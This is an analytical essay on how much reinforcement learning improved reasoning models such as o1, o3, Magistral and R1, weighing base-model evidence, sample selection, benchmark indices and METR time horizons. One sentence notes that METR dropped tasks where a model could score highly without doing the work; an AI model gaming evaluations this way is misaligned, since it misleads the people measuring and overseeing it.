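The o1 announcement shows accuracy on AIME rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning in one plot and with the compute used to answer in another. Both compute axes are logarithmic, so a steady rise means that each equal gain in accuracy takes a constant multiple of the compute. OpenAI gives no absolute figures for that compute. It says the constraints on scaling this approach differ substantially from those of pretraining, but doesn't say what they are.

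OpenAI reports that it increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another order of magnitude for o3, and that performance was still improving. The passage is about scaling reinforcement learning, so "training compute" almost certainly means RL compute. In December, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese also attributed o3's large improvement over o1 to scaling up reinforcement learning, and said the o-series models are still "just" language models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*.

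OpenAI's statements about the cause of the gains are believable, and DeepSeek's published results with a similar method support them. But "more reinforcement learning" doesn't rule out other changes. Both of OpenAI's descriptions would still be true if it had increased RL compute tenfold and also started from a better base model.

### The one gain with a known starting point

OpenAI documented one improvement for which the starting weights are known for certain. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, it resumed reinforcement learning from a checkpoint of o1, with an emphasis on hard programming problems. The additional training produced o1-ioi and raised the Codeforces rating by 134 points, from 1673 for o1 to 1807.

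OpenAI then improved the rating further without changing the weights at all. When it discarded programs that failed the public tests, the rating rose to 2092. Its full selection method brought the rating to 2214. For the olympiad, this method worked as follows:

1. Sample 10,000 programs for each subtask of a problem.
2. Have the model write generators for test inputs, and keep 256 inputs that pass its own validity checks.
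3. Group together the programs that give identical outputs on all of these inputs.
4. Rank the groups with a learned scoring function and with penalties for failed tests.
5. Submit the best program from the best group, up to the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem.

Selection thus added 407 points, three times as much as the extra training. It also helped at the olympiad, where o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 with its 50 chosen submissions and ranked in the 49th percentile. With 50 random submissions, it would have scored 156 on average. The model could often write a good program but could not reliably identify it. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

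A version of o3 later scored 396 on the same problems within the 50-submission limit. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most compute, a far simpler rule than the one it had built for o1-ioi. The simpler rule was enough because o3 did much of the checking itself. When an answer was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the two programs' outputs. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* attributes this behavior to reinforcement learning and reports that nobody designed it by hand. Training therefore seems to have moved part of the selection into the chain of thought, where the model can also fix the errors it finds.

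### Did o1 start from GPT-4o?

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. The *GPT-4o* and *o1 Preview* pages of OpenAI's developer documentation both list a cutoff of 1 October 2023, and OpenAI gives the same date for o1. One would expect the dates to match if OpenAI built the o1 models by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o's base model, because reinforcement learning needs problems and graders but no recent text.

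A shared cutoff is still fairly weak evidence. Two models pretrained separately on the same text will also have the same cutoff, as will a base model before and after mid-training if the added mathematics and code predate it.

The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis offers more direct support. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and AJ (2025) write in passing that OpenAI made o1 by running reinforcement learning on GPT-4o. They name no source, though the newsletter follows the AI companies closely. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, also concluded that o1 rests on a fixed set of pretraining data, but it inferred this from OpenAI's announcement, so its conclusion adds no new information.

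The timing fits too, since OpenAI had GPT-4o by May 2024 and o1's scores by September, which leaves little time for another full pretraining run. Altogether, it is about 90% likely that o1 started from GPT-4o's base or a close variant. It is much less certain, perhaps 50% likely, that OpenAI did no mid-training before o1's reinforcement learning, because it has published nothing about this.

### The two versions of o3

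The case for an unchanged base is weaker for the version of o3 that OpenAI released. OpenAI gives its knowledge cutoff as 1 June 2024, eight months after o1's, so OpenAI must have trained it on text that it did not use for o1.

*What is o3's base model?*, a LessWrong forum post, argued that o3 uses GPT-4o as its base because the smaller o3-mini had the same late-2023 knowledge cutoff as GPT-4o and o1. It suggested that o3 was most likely a GPT-4o fine-tuned on some of o1's outputs and then given more reinforcement learning. That would resemble how DeepSeek made R1, and would still count as a gain on a fixed base. One reply pointed out that o3-mini might come from an older small model, and that a cutoff after 2023 for the full o3 would be convincing evidence against GPT-4o. A few months after the post, the full o3 turned out to have such a cutoff, which settled the question against GPT-4o.

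However, Zenken's *ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff Has Moved to June 2024* (2025) relays an OpenAI release note of 29 January 2025, according to which an update extended the training data of GPT-4o in ChatGPT from November 2023 to June 2024, the same month as o3's cutoff. (The November date differs by a month from the one in the developer documentation.) The simplest explanation is that OpenAI continued training GPT-4o's base on newer text and used the updated model for both products. It could also have pretrained a new model on data collected in mid-2024 and used that for both. Patel and AJ note that OpenAI has updated GPT-4o many times since its first release, so "o3 uses GPT-4o" can be true of an updated version but false of the original.

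The early o3 checkpoint is more informative. OpenAI tested it on twelve Codeforces contests, the oldest from 23 December 2023, and states that all of them took place after o3's training data cutoff. This checkpoint therefore had no training text from 2024, which is consistent with it having the same base model as GPT-4o and o1. The olympiad result came from a later version, which *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* says included "additional fresher training data". OpenAI thus seems to have added newer data during o3's development.

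The early o3 checkpoint was already as good at programming contests as the model OpenAI released, with a Codeforces rating of 2724 against 2706. The two ratings may come from different contests or settings, so the 18-point difference is not meaningful. The fresher data may have improved o3's knowledge of the world, but o3 did not need it to reach this level on Codeforces. If the early checkpoint shared o1's base, as its cutoff and OpenAI's account both suggest, then the rise on Codeforces was a fixed-base gain, even though the released model had a different base.

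Later reporting makes a full new pretraining run for o3 less likely. In *TPUv7*, another SemiAnalysis piece, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in November that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a new, broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o. If that is right, o3 cannot be built on such a run. They do not say how they know, and their claim does not rule out smaller pretraining runs or any amount of mid-training.

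OpenAI has confirmed that it trained both o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning and that o3 received far more of it. Its documents also show that the early o3 checkpoint had no training data from 2024 and that the released o3 did. Only reporting and inference support the claims that GPT-4o and o1 share a base model and that o3 involved no new pretraining run. A fair estimate is about an 80% chance that the early checkpoint started from the same pretrained model as o1, and about a 75% chance that the released version involved no new pretraining from scratch. But the improvement from o1 to the released o3 very probably isn't a fixed-base gain in the strict sense, because o3 also had further training on newer text.

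### The preview was not the product

Some of the most striking results associated with o3 came from o3-preview. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that it scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles from the first ARC-AGI benchmark, and 87.5% with much more compute. GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize later added that OpenAI had confirmed the released o3 was a different version.

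The two preview scores came from different numbers of attempts per puzzle, 6 in the low-compute setting and 1,024 in the high-compute one. The first run used 33.5 million tokens and the second used 5.7 billion, but both averaged about 56,000 per attempt. So the additional 12 points came from more attempts of the same length and some method of choosing among them. ARC Prize speculated that o3 searches through possible chains of thought under the guidance of a second model, somewhat like a game-playing program. But separate attempts by an ordinary language model would produce the same token totals, and that explanation fits McAleese's description better.

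ARC Prize now puts o3's cost at $26 per puzzle in the cheaper setting and $4,560 in the expensive one, compared with about $5 for a person. These estimates depend on an assumed price per token, which ARC Prize has changed more than once. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) quotes the first published figure for the cheaper setting, $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, April 2025) reported that the estimate for the expensive setting had risen from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per puzzle. The current figures use $80 per million tokens, the price of o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer. The number of tokens is a steadier measure, at 335,000 per puzzle in the cheaper setting and 57 million in the expensive one.

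The released o3 scored much lower than the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one. The Decoder puts it about 20 percent above o1 on that benchmark, presumably in percentage points. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored no higher than 3% at either setting. OpenAI lists the released model at $8 per million output tokens, so an answer as long as the preview's average attempt would cost about 45 cents.

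With 100 puzzles, a fall from 75.7% to 53% is more than three times its standard error, so chance is not a good explanation. At least three other factors could explain it: OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, the preview made several attempts at each puzzle, and the two were different models. ARC Prize had not tested a preview without the puzzle training when it published the scores, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each factor contributed. The 75.7% and 87.5% scores are therefore poor evidence of what reinforcement learning does for abilities it doesn't directly train.

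The same announcement included a result on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The Decoder reports that o3 solved about 25% of them, while the best earlier models solved about 2%. Tamay Besiroglu, who helped develop the benchmark, had thought such a score was at least a year away. Like the ARC-AGI scores, this score is for the December model and should not be attributed to the o3 that people could use from April.

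### How much of o3's lead over o1 came from training

Better formatting, a common problem in such comparisons, is unlikely to account for much of the difference between o1 and o3, because both are finished reasoning models that can follow instructions and format an answer. A bigger problem for the comparison is that OpenAI increased the amount of thinking by an order of magnitude along with the training.

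OpenAI states that o3 outperforms o1 in ChatGPT at the same latency and cost, and that it does better on AIME 2025 at every level of spending. If so, longer answers cannot explain the whole gain, unless o3 costs less per token and can therefore write more for the same money. OpenAI published no comparison at equal answer length.

On AIME 2024, o3 scored 91.6%, 17 points above o1, or about five more problems out of 30. The difference is less than twice its standard error if the two scores are independent. The contest took place in February 2024, after o1's training cutoff but before that of the released o3, so o3's training data may have included discussions of the problems. o3 also scored 88.9% on AIME 2025, which took place after its cutoff, and this suggests that any such advantage was small. With a single attempt at each problem, o3 came close on AIME 2024 to the 93% that o1 had reached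 when OpenAI let it make 1,000 attempts at each problem and chose among them with a learned scoring function.

The Codeforces ratings show a much larger gap of 1,051 points. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one of finishing ahead in a contest, so o1 would almost never beat o3. However, the o3 rating includes a selection step. OpenAI sampled 1,162 programs for each problem and used a learned scoring function to choose up to ten submissions. It also published how many programs were correct for each of the 102 problems, so the effect of selection can be estimated. One random submission per problem would solve about 45% of the problems on average, and ten would solve about 61%. The chosen submissions solved 73 problems, or 72%. For one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct, and the scoring function still ranked one of them first.

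OpenAI gives no rating for o3 without this selection, so o1-ioi with its full selection method, rated 2214, is a fairer comparison than o1. o3 leads it by 510 points, about half its lead over o1. This is a conservative estimate of the effect of training, because o1-ioi had received additional reinforcement learning on programming and used a selection method that OpenAI had designed for programming contests.

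SWE-bench Verified gives the strongest evidence that training itself improved the model. The early o3 checkpoint scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 on the benchmark's 500 tasks, a gap about seven times its standard error. By comparison, R1 had gained only 7 points over V3. OpenAI used no special selection strategy. Each model had up to five tries to produce a candidate change to the code, and the scores are averages over three trials. Part of the gain must come from o3 learning to use tools through reinforcement learning. OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to edit files or run code, so that model relied on Agentless, an outside program that organised the task for it. The source of the gain hardly matters to an AI developer, because a model that has learned to work in a real codebase is more useful for research either way.

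Most of the SWE-bench gain and at least about half of the Codeforces gain can thus be attributed to training. Newer text is unlikely to have caused either gain, because both results come from early o3 checkpoints, and the one OpenAI tested on Codeforces was trained on no data from 2024. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of the improvement from training came from the larger RL budget and how much from better training problems, improved algorithms, or mid-training on older text.

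## Other releases, and the gains on common measures

Many developers released reasoning models in 2025. The clearest fixed-base gain after DeepSeek's comes from the French company Mistral, which published scores for the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Most other releases fail at least one of the checks for such a gain, usually because the developer did not name the base model or modified it in ways besides reinforcement learning. Because developers choose which benchmarks to report, the size of the gains is easier to judge on scales that combine many tasks.

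### Magistral, a second clean case

Mistral released Magistral Medium in June 2025, about five weeks after Mistral Medium 3, the chat model it starts from. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral trained it from that model with reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning on examples of reasoning from its own or anyone else's models.

The table gives the scores in percent. The same gain in percentage points means different things on easy and hard tests, so the last column shows how much the odds of a correct answer grew. The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so a score of 50% means odds of 1 and 75% means odds of 3. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from dozens of academic subjects. Function calling means using outside software through correctly written commands.

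| Benchmark | Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral Medium | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.8 | 73.6 | 7.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.2 | 64.9 | 6.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 29.1 | 59.4 | 3.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 30.0 | 50.3 | 2.4 |
| Aider Polyglot | 28.9 | 47.1 | 2.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 4.4 | 9.0 | 2.1 |
| GPQA | 59.6 | 70.8 | 1.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.0 | 94.3 | 1.6 |
| IFEval (Mistral's version) | 86.8 | 87.4 | 1.1 |
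| Function calling (Mistral's test) | 87.2 | 87.4 | 1.0 |

Mistral describes the AIME 2024 gain as nearly 50%, meaning 47 percentage points, which almost tripled the score. With 30 problems, the gain is about four times its standard error, and the AIME 2025 score rose by nearly the same amount. Better formatting can't explain much of the gain, because Mistral Medium 3 was already a finished chat model that followed instructions well.

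Giving the old model more attempts did not close the gap either. With 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem and a majority vote, Mistral Medium 3 scored 43.4%, 30 points below a single attempt by Magistral Medium. The 64 attempts together probably used more tokens than any single Magistral answer could. Mistral capped each answer at 40,000 tokens, and 64 attempts exceed that total if they average more than 625 tokens each, which is likely for contest mathematics. DeepSeek had found the same result when comparing R1 with GPT-4o, but those models have different bases, while Mistral's two models had the same starting weights.

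Reinforcement learning raised the LiveCodeBench score by 30 points on version 5 and by 20 on version 6, which has newer problems. Mistral Medium 3 scored about the same on both versions, so the newer problems don't seem to be much harder. The 20-point gain is safer to quote, because Mistral collected its training problems from programming contests, as LiveCodeBench does, and some of them may overlap with version 5.

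Mistral has also not disclosed what Mistral Medium 3 was trained on. By early 2025 the web contained plenty of text written by reasoning models, and some of it may have been in the model's training data before reinforcement learning began. Magistral still counts as a fixed-base gain, but the gain might have been smaller on a model pretrained a year earlier.

### How Mistral's recipe differed from DeepSeek's

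Mistral used GRPO with several changes. It dropped the KL penalty because the model drifted far from the reference copy anyway and keeping the copy used compute. It discarded every group whose attempts had all succeeded or all failed. It also raised the upper clipping limit to between 0.26 and 0.28. The limit is proportional to a token's current probability, so a token with a probability of 1% can rise much less in one update than a token at 50%. A higher limit lets unusual but useful reasoning steps become common sooner.

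In training Magistral Medium, Mistral gave each attempt 0.1 points for the right format and 0.9 for a correct answer or a program that passed all its tests. An attempt lost up to 0.1 points as it approached the length limit, and gained 0.1 if the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language. To train this consistency, Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages. The language reward largely prevented the kind of language mixing that had made R1-Zero hard to read. Magistral Medium scores 4 to 10 points lower on AIME 2024 in those six languages than in English, but Mistral says the starting model shows roughly the same drop.

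Mistral put much of its work into choosing problems. It began with 699,000 mathematics problems and kept 38,000. It first had an older model, Mistral Large 2, try each problem 16 times, and removed the problems that the model never solved or nearly always solved. It trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the rest by reinforcement learning, then used that stronger model to grade the whole original collection again. With Mistral Large 2 alone, the team would have thrown out many hard problems as unsolvable. To remove problems with faulty answer keys, Mistral also dropped any problem in the second pass for which most of the stronger model's attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the official one. It added 35,000 programming problems.

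During training, Mistral gave the model harder problems as it improved and raised the answer length allowed without penalty from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then 32,000. Some of the gain therefore came with longer answers, as it did for R1-Zero. Mistral does not state how much compute the training used.

### What distillation would have added

Mistral also tested how much reasoning text from a stronger model would improve the result. It fine-tuned Mistral Medium 3 on about 1.3 million answers written by R1 and then applied reinforcement learning, which raised the AIME 2025 score by more than 12 points over fine-tuning alone. The final model performed about as well as R1 in mathematics and code. Mistral lists R1 at 70.0% on AIME 2025, and Magistral Medium reached 64.9% without R1's text, so reinforcement learning alone produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain on that contest.

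Mistral's smaller release, the 24-billion-parameter Magistral Small, is only a partial fixed-base case because Mistral fine-tuned it on answers from Magistral Medium before the reinforcement learning. Some of its ability may therefore come from the larger model. On AIME 2024, a version trained by fine-tuning alone scored 65.4%, one trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 65.8%, and the released model, trained with both, scored 70.7%.

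Rastogi and colleagues point out that this contradicts DeepSeek's finding for small models, where distillation beat reinforcement learning by 26 points on the same contest. But the two experiments differ somewhat. DeepSeek distilled from R1, a stronger teacher than Magistral Medium. Mistral's small model may also have been stronger before reinforcement learning. In another Mistral experiment, the 24-billion-parameter starting checkpoint already scored 32.2% on AIME 2024, more than the larger Mistral Medium 3 and surprisingly high for a small chat model. If the version trained by reinforcement learning alone began from the same checkpoint, less of its final score came from that training. Even so, a 24-billion-parameter model can evidently gain a lot from reinforcement learning with a good recipe.

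### Releases that are harder to verify

The next table sorts the main releases by how well their gains qualify as fixed-base gains. "Partial" means the starting model is known but the later training included more than reinforcement learning.

| Release | Starting model | Time between releases | Reported result | Fixed-base gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral Medium (June 2025) | Mistral Medium 3 | 5 weeks | AIME 2024: 26.8% to 73.6% | Clean |
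| QwQ-32B (March 2025) | Qwen2.5-32B | 5½ months | "Comparable" to R1 | Partial: fine-tuning on undisclosed examples |
| Kimi k1.5 (January 2025) | A Moonshot base model | Unclear | AIME: 77.5% after training | Unverifiable |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Possibly Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 months | Gains on GPQA and mathematics | Unverifiable |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Possibly Grok 3's base | 5 months | No matched pair of scores | Unverifiable |
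| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi-K2-Base | 6 months | AIME 2025: 49.5% before | No: about 15 trillion more tokens |

QwQ-32B comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Qwen's *QwQ-32B*, the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, names the base and lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the later training. It doesn't give the amount of compute used for reinforcement learning or the source of the fine-tuning examples. The source matters for comparison with DeepSeek, which had already tried both reinforcement learning and distillation on this base. Willison (2025) quotes Qwen's claim that the model performs comparably to R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME 2024. If the claim holds on that contest, QwQ-32B is more than 30 points ahead of DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning version and about 7 points ahead of the distilled one. Qwen may have had a better training method, but it could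 also have fine-tuned on another model's reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning, the combination that worked best for Mistral.

QwQ-32B's parity with R1 doesn't seem to extend to general knowledge. Its Hugging Face page shows a leaderboard score of 69.1% on MMLU-Pro, while R1 scored about 84% in DeepSeek's own tests. Different test settings may explain some of the gap, but a model with 32 billion parameters can also store much less knowledge than one with 671 billion, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems does little to make up for that.

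Moonshot AI announced Kimi k1.5 in the same month as R1. The company credited the results mainly to longer contexts and better reinforcement learning. It used neither tree search nor a reward model that scores individual steps, both of which DeepSeek had also given up on. The reported scores match o1's: 77.5% on AIME, 96.2% on MATH-500 and the 94th percentile on Codeforces. They are for the finished model, so they don't measure how much reinforcement learning added.

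It is unclear whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained from the same starting weights as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) treats it as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, because its developer, Anthropic, described the new model without extended thinking as an upgraded version of the old one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, considers this assumption plausible but not established, and "upgraded" could refer to mid-training or many other changes. The difference between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 also can't be counted as a fixed-base gain without documentation that they share a starting point.

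OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, may be a similar case. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an article in which Edelman, Denain and colleagues argue that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training of a smaller model. GPT-5 would then be a large gain from post-training, though OpenAI has not named the base model.

Any improvement in Kimi K2.5 over the original K2 includes the effects of further pretraining, so knowing its base model is not enough to isolate the gains from reinforcement learning. According to NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot continued pretraining Kimi-K2-Base on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, roughly as many as the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to pretrain V3-Base from scratch. Olmo 3.1 Think is a cleaner example from late 2025 because its developers only extended an existing reinforcement-learning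 run, by about 113,000 GPU-hours.

The chat models used as baselines have also improved. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 49.5% on AIME 2025 and 75.1% on GPQA Diamond without extended thinking. R1, a dedicated reasoning model, had scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond six months earlier. Much of the post-training of chat models now uses the same methods as reasoning models, or text that reasoning models wrote, so the difference in scores between a company's chat model and its reasoning model increasingly understates the gains from reinforcement learning.

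### Eighteen points in eleven months

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model, so that researchers can compare models even after older tests have become too easy. For each benchmark, an S-shaped curve relates a model's index value to its expected score.

The index has no natural unit, but scores on single benchmarks give an idea of what a few points mean. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano has an index value of 138.8 and solved 8% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 mini, about three points higher at 142.0, solved 19%.

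The values below come from Epoch AI's 2026 table. The rates are calculated from the release dates.

| Model | Released | Index | Gain over row above | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | – | – |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.9 | 7.1 | 21 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.8 | 26 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 4.4 | 13 |

The rates for single steps are not very meaningful because they depend on when OpenAI chose to release each model. For example, OpenAI published scores for the full o1 in September 2024, three months before releasing it. Over the whole period of about eleven months, the index rose by 18.3 points, a rate of about 20 points a year.

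Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. At the earlier rate, a gain of 18.3 points would have taken more than two years. Epoch AI warns that index values from before 2023 are unreliable, so the earlier rate is uncertain, but it would have to be more than twice as high to match OpenAI's pace.

A comparison with the later rate is much less informative, because o1 and o3 are among the models used to fit that trend and so should roughly keep up with it. o1 alone held the top position for a little over three months, the longest lead since GPT-4's. The trend also tracks the leading model from any company, while the table covers only OpenAI's models. If a rival model scored higher than GPT-4o in mid-2024, the rise at the frontier would be smaller than 18 points.

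Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, but the index can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other changes. The released o3, for example, was trained on newer text, so the last row of the table is probably not a strict fixed-base gain. The 13.9-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 is more likely to be one.

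### From six minutes to two hours

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, uses tasks closer to an AI developer's daily work, mostly from software engineering and research. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports time horizons of five to six minutes for GPT-4o and about two hours for o3 on its new set of 228 tasks, at least a 20-fold increase. The two releases were eleven months apart, so the horizon doubled about every eleven weeks. At the 28-week doubling time of METR's trend since 2019, it would have grown by a factor of only 3.3, to about 20 minutes.

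On METR's older set of 170 tasks, the horizon is 9 minutes for GPT-4o and 94 minutes for o3, so the increase is only about half as large as on the new tasks. That gives a doubling time of about 14 weeks, which is still half that of the long-run trend. METR's estimates for the new tasks are also imprecise, with ranges of 3 to 10 minutes for GPT-4o and 73 to 201 minutes for o3. Even the smallest increase within those ranges, from 10 minutes to 73, gives a doubling time of 17 weeks.

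METR's faster recent trend, like the index, includes these models, so it isn't an independent measure of their gains. Since the start of 2024, the time horizon has doubled about every 13 weeks on the new tasks and every 16 weeks on the old ones. METR's comparison has no horizon for o1, so it doesn't show how much of the growth came before o3 learned to use tools. Grok 4's horizon on the old tasks is 109 minutes, slightly longer than o3's, but the ranges overlap almost completely, and there is no Grok 3 figure to show a gain between the two Grok models.

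METR also had to fix or drop some tasks, for example because the instructions were confusing or a model could get a high score without doing the work. Estimates of two-hour horizons are nevertheless fairly reliable. The least certain part of the new task set is the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more; METR timed people on only five of them.

### What the step was worth in pretraining compute

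Another measure of the gain is how many times as much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1's scores, which Epoch AI calls the compute-equivalent gain. To estimate it, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating benchmark score to pretraining compute across a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divides that by the compute of the model without reasoning training.

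In an invented example, a chat model scores 50% and the curve reaches 75% at nine times the compute, so a reasoning model that scores 75% has a gain of 9x. If the curve is logistic, the simplest S-shaped kind, the odds of a correct answer grow as a power of compute. Here the odds triple each time compute grows ninefold, so a score of 90% (odds of 9) corresponds to a gain of 81x, and a score of 95% (odds of 19) to 361x. The calculation's main weakness is this sensitivity near the top of a benchmark, where five percentage points can change the estimated gain more than fourfold.

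Epoch AI finds that o1, at its high reasoning setting, has a gain of about 9x over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. It repeated the calculation on the hardest level of MATH and on a mock AIME, and for the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its central estimate is about 10x, and individual estimates range from 1x to 100x. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from. If both figures are right, reasoning training was at least eight times as efficient as more pretraining on these benchmarks, not counting the extra compute needed for longer answers.

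Longer answers account for a large part of the gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking on the same weights, so Epoch AI could estimate the effects of training and extra thinking separately. It attributes roughly half of the gain to each. Since the two effects multiply, a total gain of 10x would mean about 3x from each. The share attributed to training is probably too high, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking off. Turning it on multiplies the token count by another 10 to 20.

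Another problem pushes the estimate the other way. Newer GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the curve attributes the whole improvement to compute. This overstates the effect of extra compute and so understates how much would be needed to match o1. Epoch AI also had few models to work with and is unsure which base model o3 uses. It did not attempt the calculation for R1, partly because data were missing and partly because V3 had already learned from an R1 model built on the older V2.5.

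The estimate is best read as an order of magnitude. Epoch AI calls it highly uncertain but sees fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on at least some benchmarks, which seems right. The high end of the range has little practical meaning, because nobody could have achieved such a gain through pretraining at the time. Epoch AI notes that there isn't enough text to pretrain a frontier model with many orders of magnitude more compute.

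### Large gains in mathematics, small ones in writing and recall

The gains varied widely by subject. For Magistral Medium, the odds of a correct answer grew about sevenfold in contest mathematics, two- to fourfold in programming, and hardly at all in following instructions and calling functions. Similarly, R1's odds were six times V3's on AIME 2024 but only 1.3 times V3's on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. This pattern is consistent with training that teaches a model to work through problems but adds few new facts.

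Gains from reinforcement learning carry over between subjects where careful step-by-step work helps. Rastogi and colleagues trained their 24-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and, separately, on code alone. Training on mathematics raised the AIME 2024 score by 30 points and the LiveCodeBench score by 16. Training on code raised LiveCodeBench by 20 points and AIME by 17.5. Training on the other subject thus gave about 60% of the gain from direct training on AIME and 80% on LiveCodeBench.

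Magistral Medium also improved on questions with images, although Mistral trained on text only. It gained 5 points on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, and 12 on a harder version that puts the question inside the image. The improvement was largest on science questions that call for reasoning in words. By contrast, Epoch AI finds that reasoning models barely do better than other models on GeoBench, a test of guessing where a photograph was taken, perhaps because the hard part is seeing and remembering.

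Creative writing benefits little too. Epoch AI sees hardly any effect of reasoning on Lech Mazur's Writing, a benchmark for short fiction, and cites OpenAI's finding that o1-preview was barely better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing text. The usual explanation, which is probably partly right, is that no program can check whether a story is good, so developers can't easily train for it. There are exceptions, though. On AidanBench, which asks for many different answers to open-ended questions, o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a model known for its writing and probably trained with more compute. R1 also scored well above V3 on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares general answers, though most of the gain came from the last training stage, in which DeepSeek used a learned reward model.

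Among the benchmarks for which it had suitable pairs of models, Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on only about 10%, and gains of more than 5 points on most of the others. These gains are broader than those from many earlier post-training methods, which often helped with only a narrow set of tasks. But most benchmarks have short tasks with easily checked answers, where reinforcement learning works best, so the share with no improvement would likely be larger in a fair sample of people's actual work.

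Gains in software engineering vary more between developers than gains in mathematics do. On SWE-bench Verified, R1 improved by only 7 points over V3 after little reinforcement learning on such tasks, while an early o3, which had learned to use tools, gained 23 points over o1. Mistral trained Magistral Medium only on contest problems, but the model still gained 18 points in editing code, which suggests that such training helps somewhat with more practical programming. o3's two-hour time horizon on METR's tasks is better evidence that reinforcement learning can improve longer work, but those tasks are also scored automatically. None of these benchmarks directly measures work that is both long and hard to check, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

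## Whether the training adds ability or draws out what the base model had

Reinforcement learning may have produced the gains described so far by teaching models to solve problems that were beyond them. Or it may only have led them to produce more often the solutions that the base model already found occasionally, which is called elicitation. A single-attempt score can't separate the two, because either could raise it from 15% to 75%. If the training only elicits, the gains end once the model reliably does everything the base model could do occasionally.

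### The pass@k test

Most researchers study this question by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. Suppose that a base model solves each problem in a test on 2% of attempts, and that after reinforcement learning it solves half of the problems on 90% of attempts and never solves the other half.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
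| 8 | 15% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

With k attempts per problem, the base model scores 1 − 0.98^k and the trained model scores half of 1 − 0.1^k, so the base model leads from 35 attempts on. The trained model is better for anyone who asks each question once, but it solves nothing that the base model couldn't, and it can no longer solve half of the problems. If training had added ability, one would expect the trained model to stay ahead at large k.

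"Never" in such a test only means "not in k attempts". When 256 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 1.2% (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/256)). A language model also gives every possible text some tiny probability, so any base model would solve every problem given an astronomical number of attempts. The test is therefore informative only for values of k that are practical to run.

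### Base models catch up at tens to hundreds of attempts

The best-known use of the test is by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each with a version that another team had trained by reinforcement learning. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024, with k up to 128 on most of them and up to 1,024 on the two smallest. They made similar comparisons for programming and for questions about images, but the starting models in those comparisons had already had some fine-tuning.

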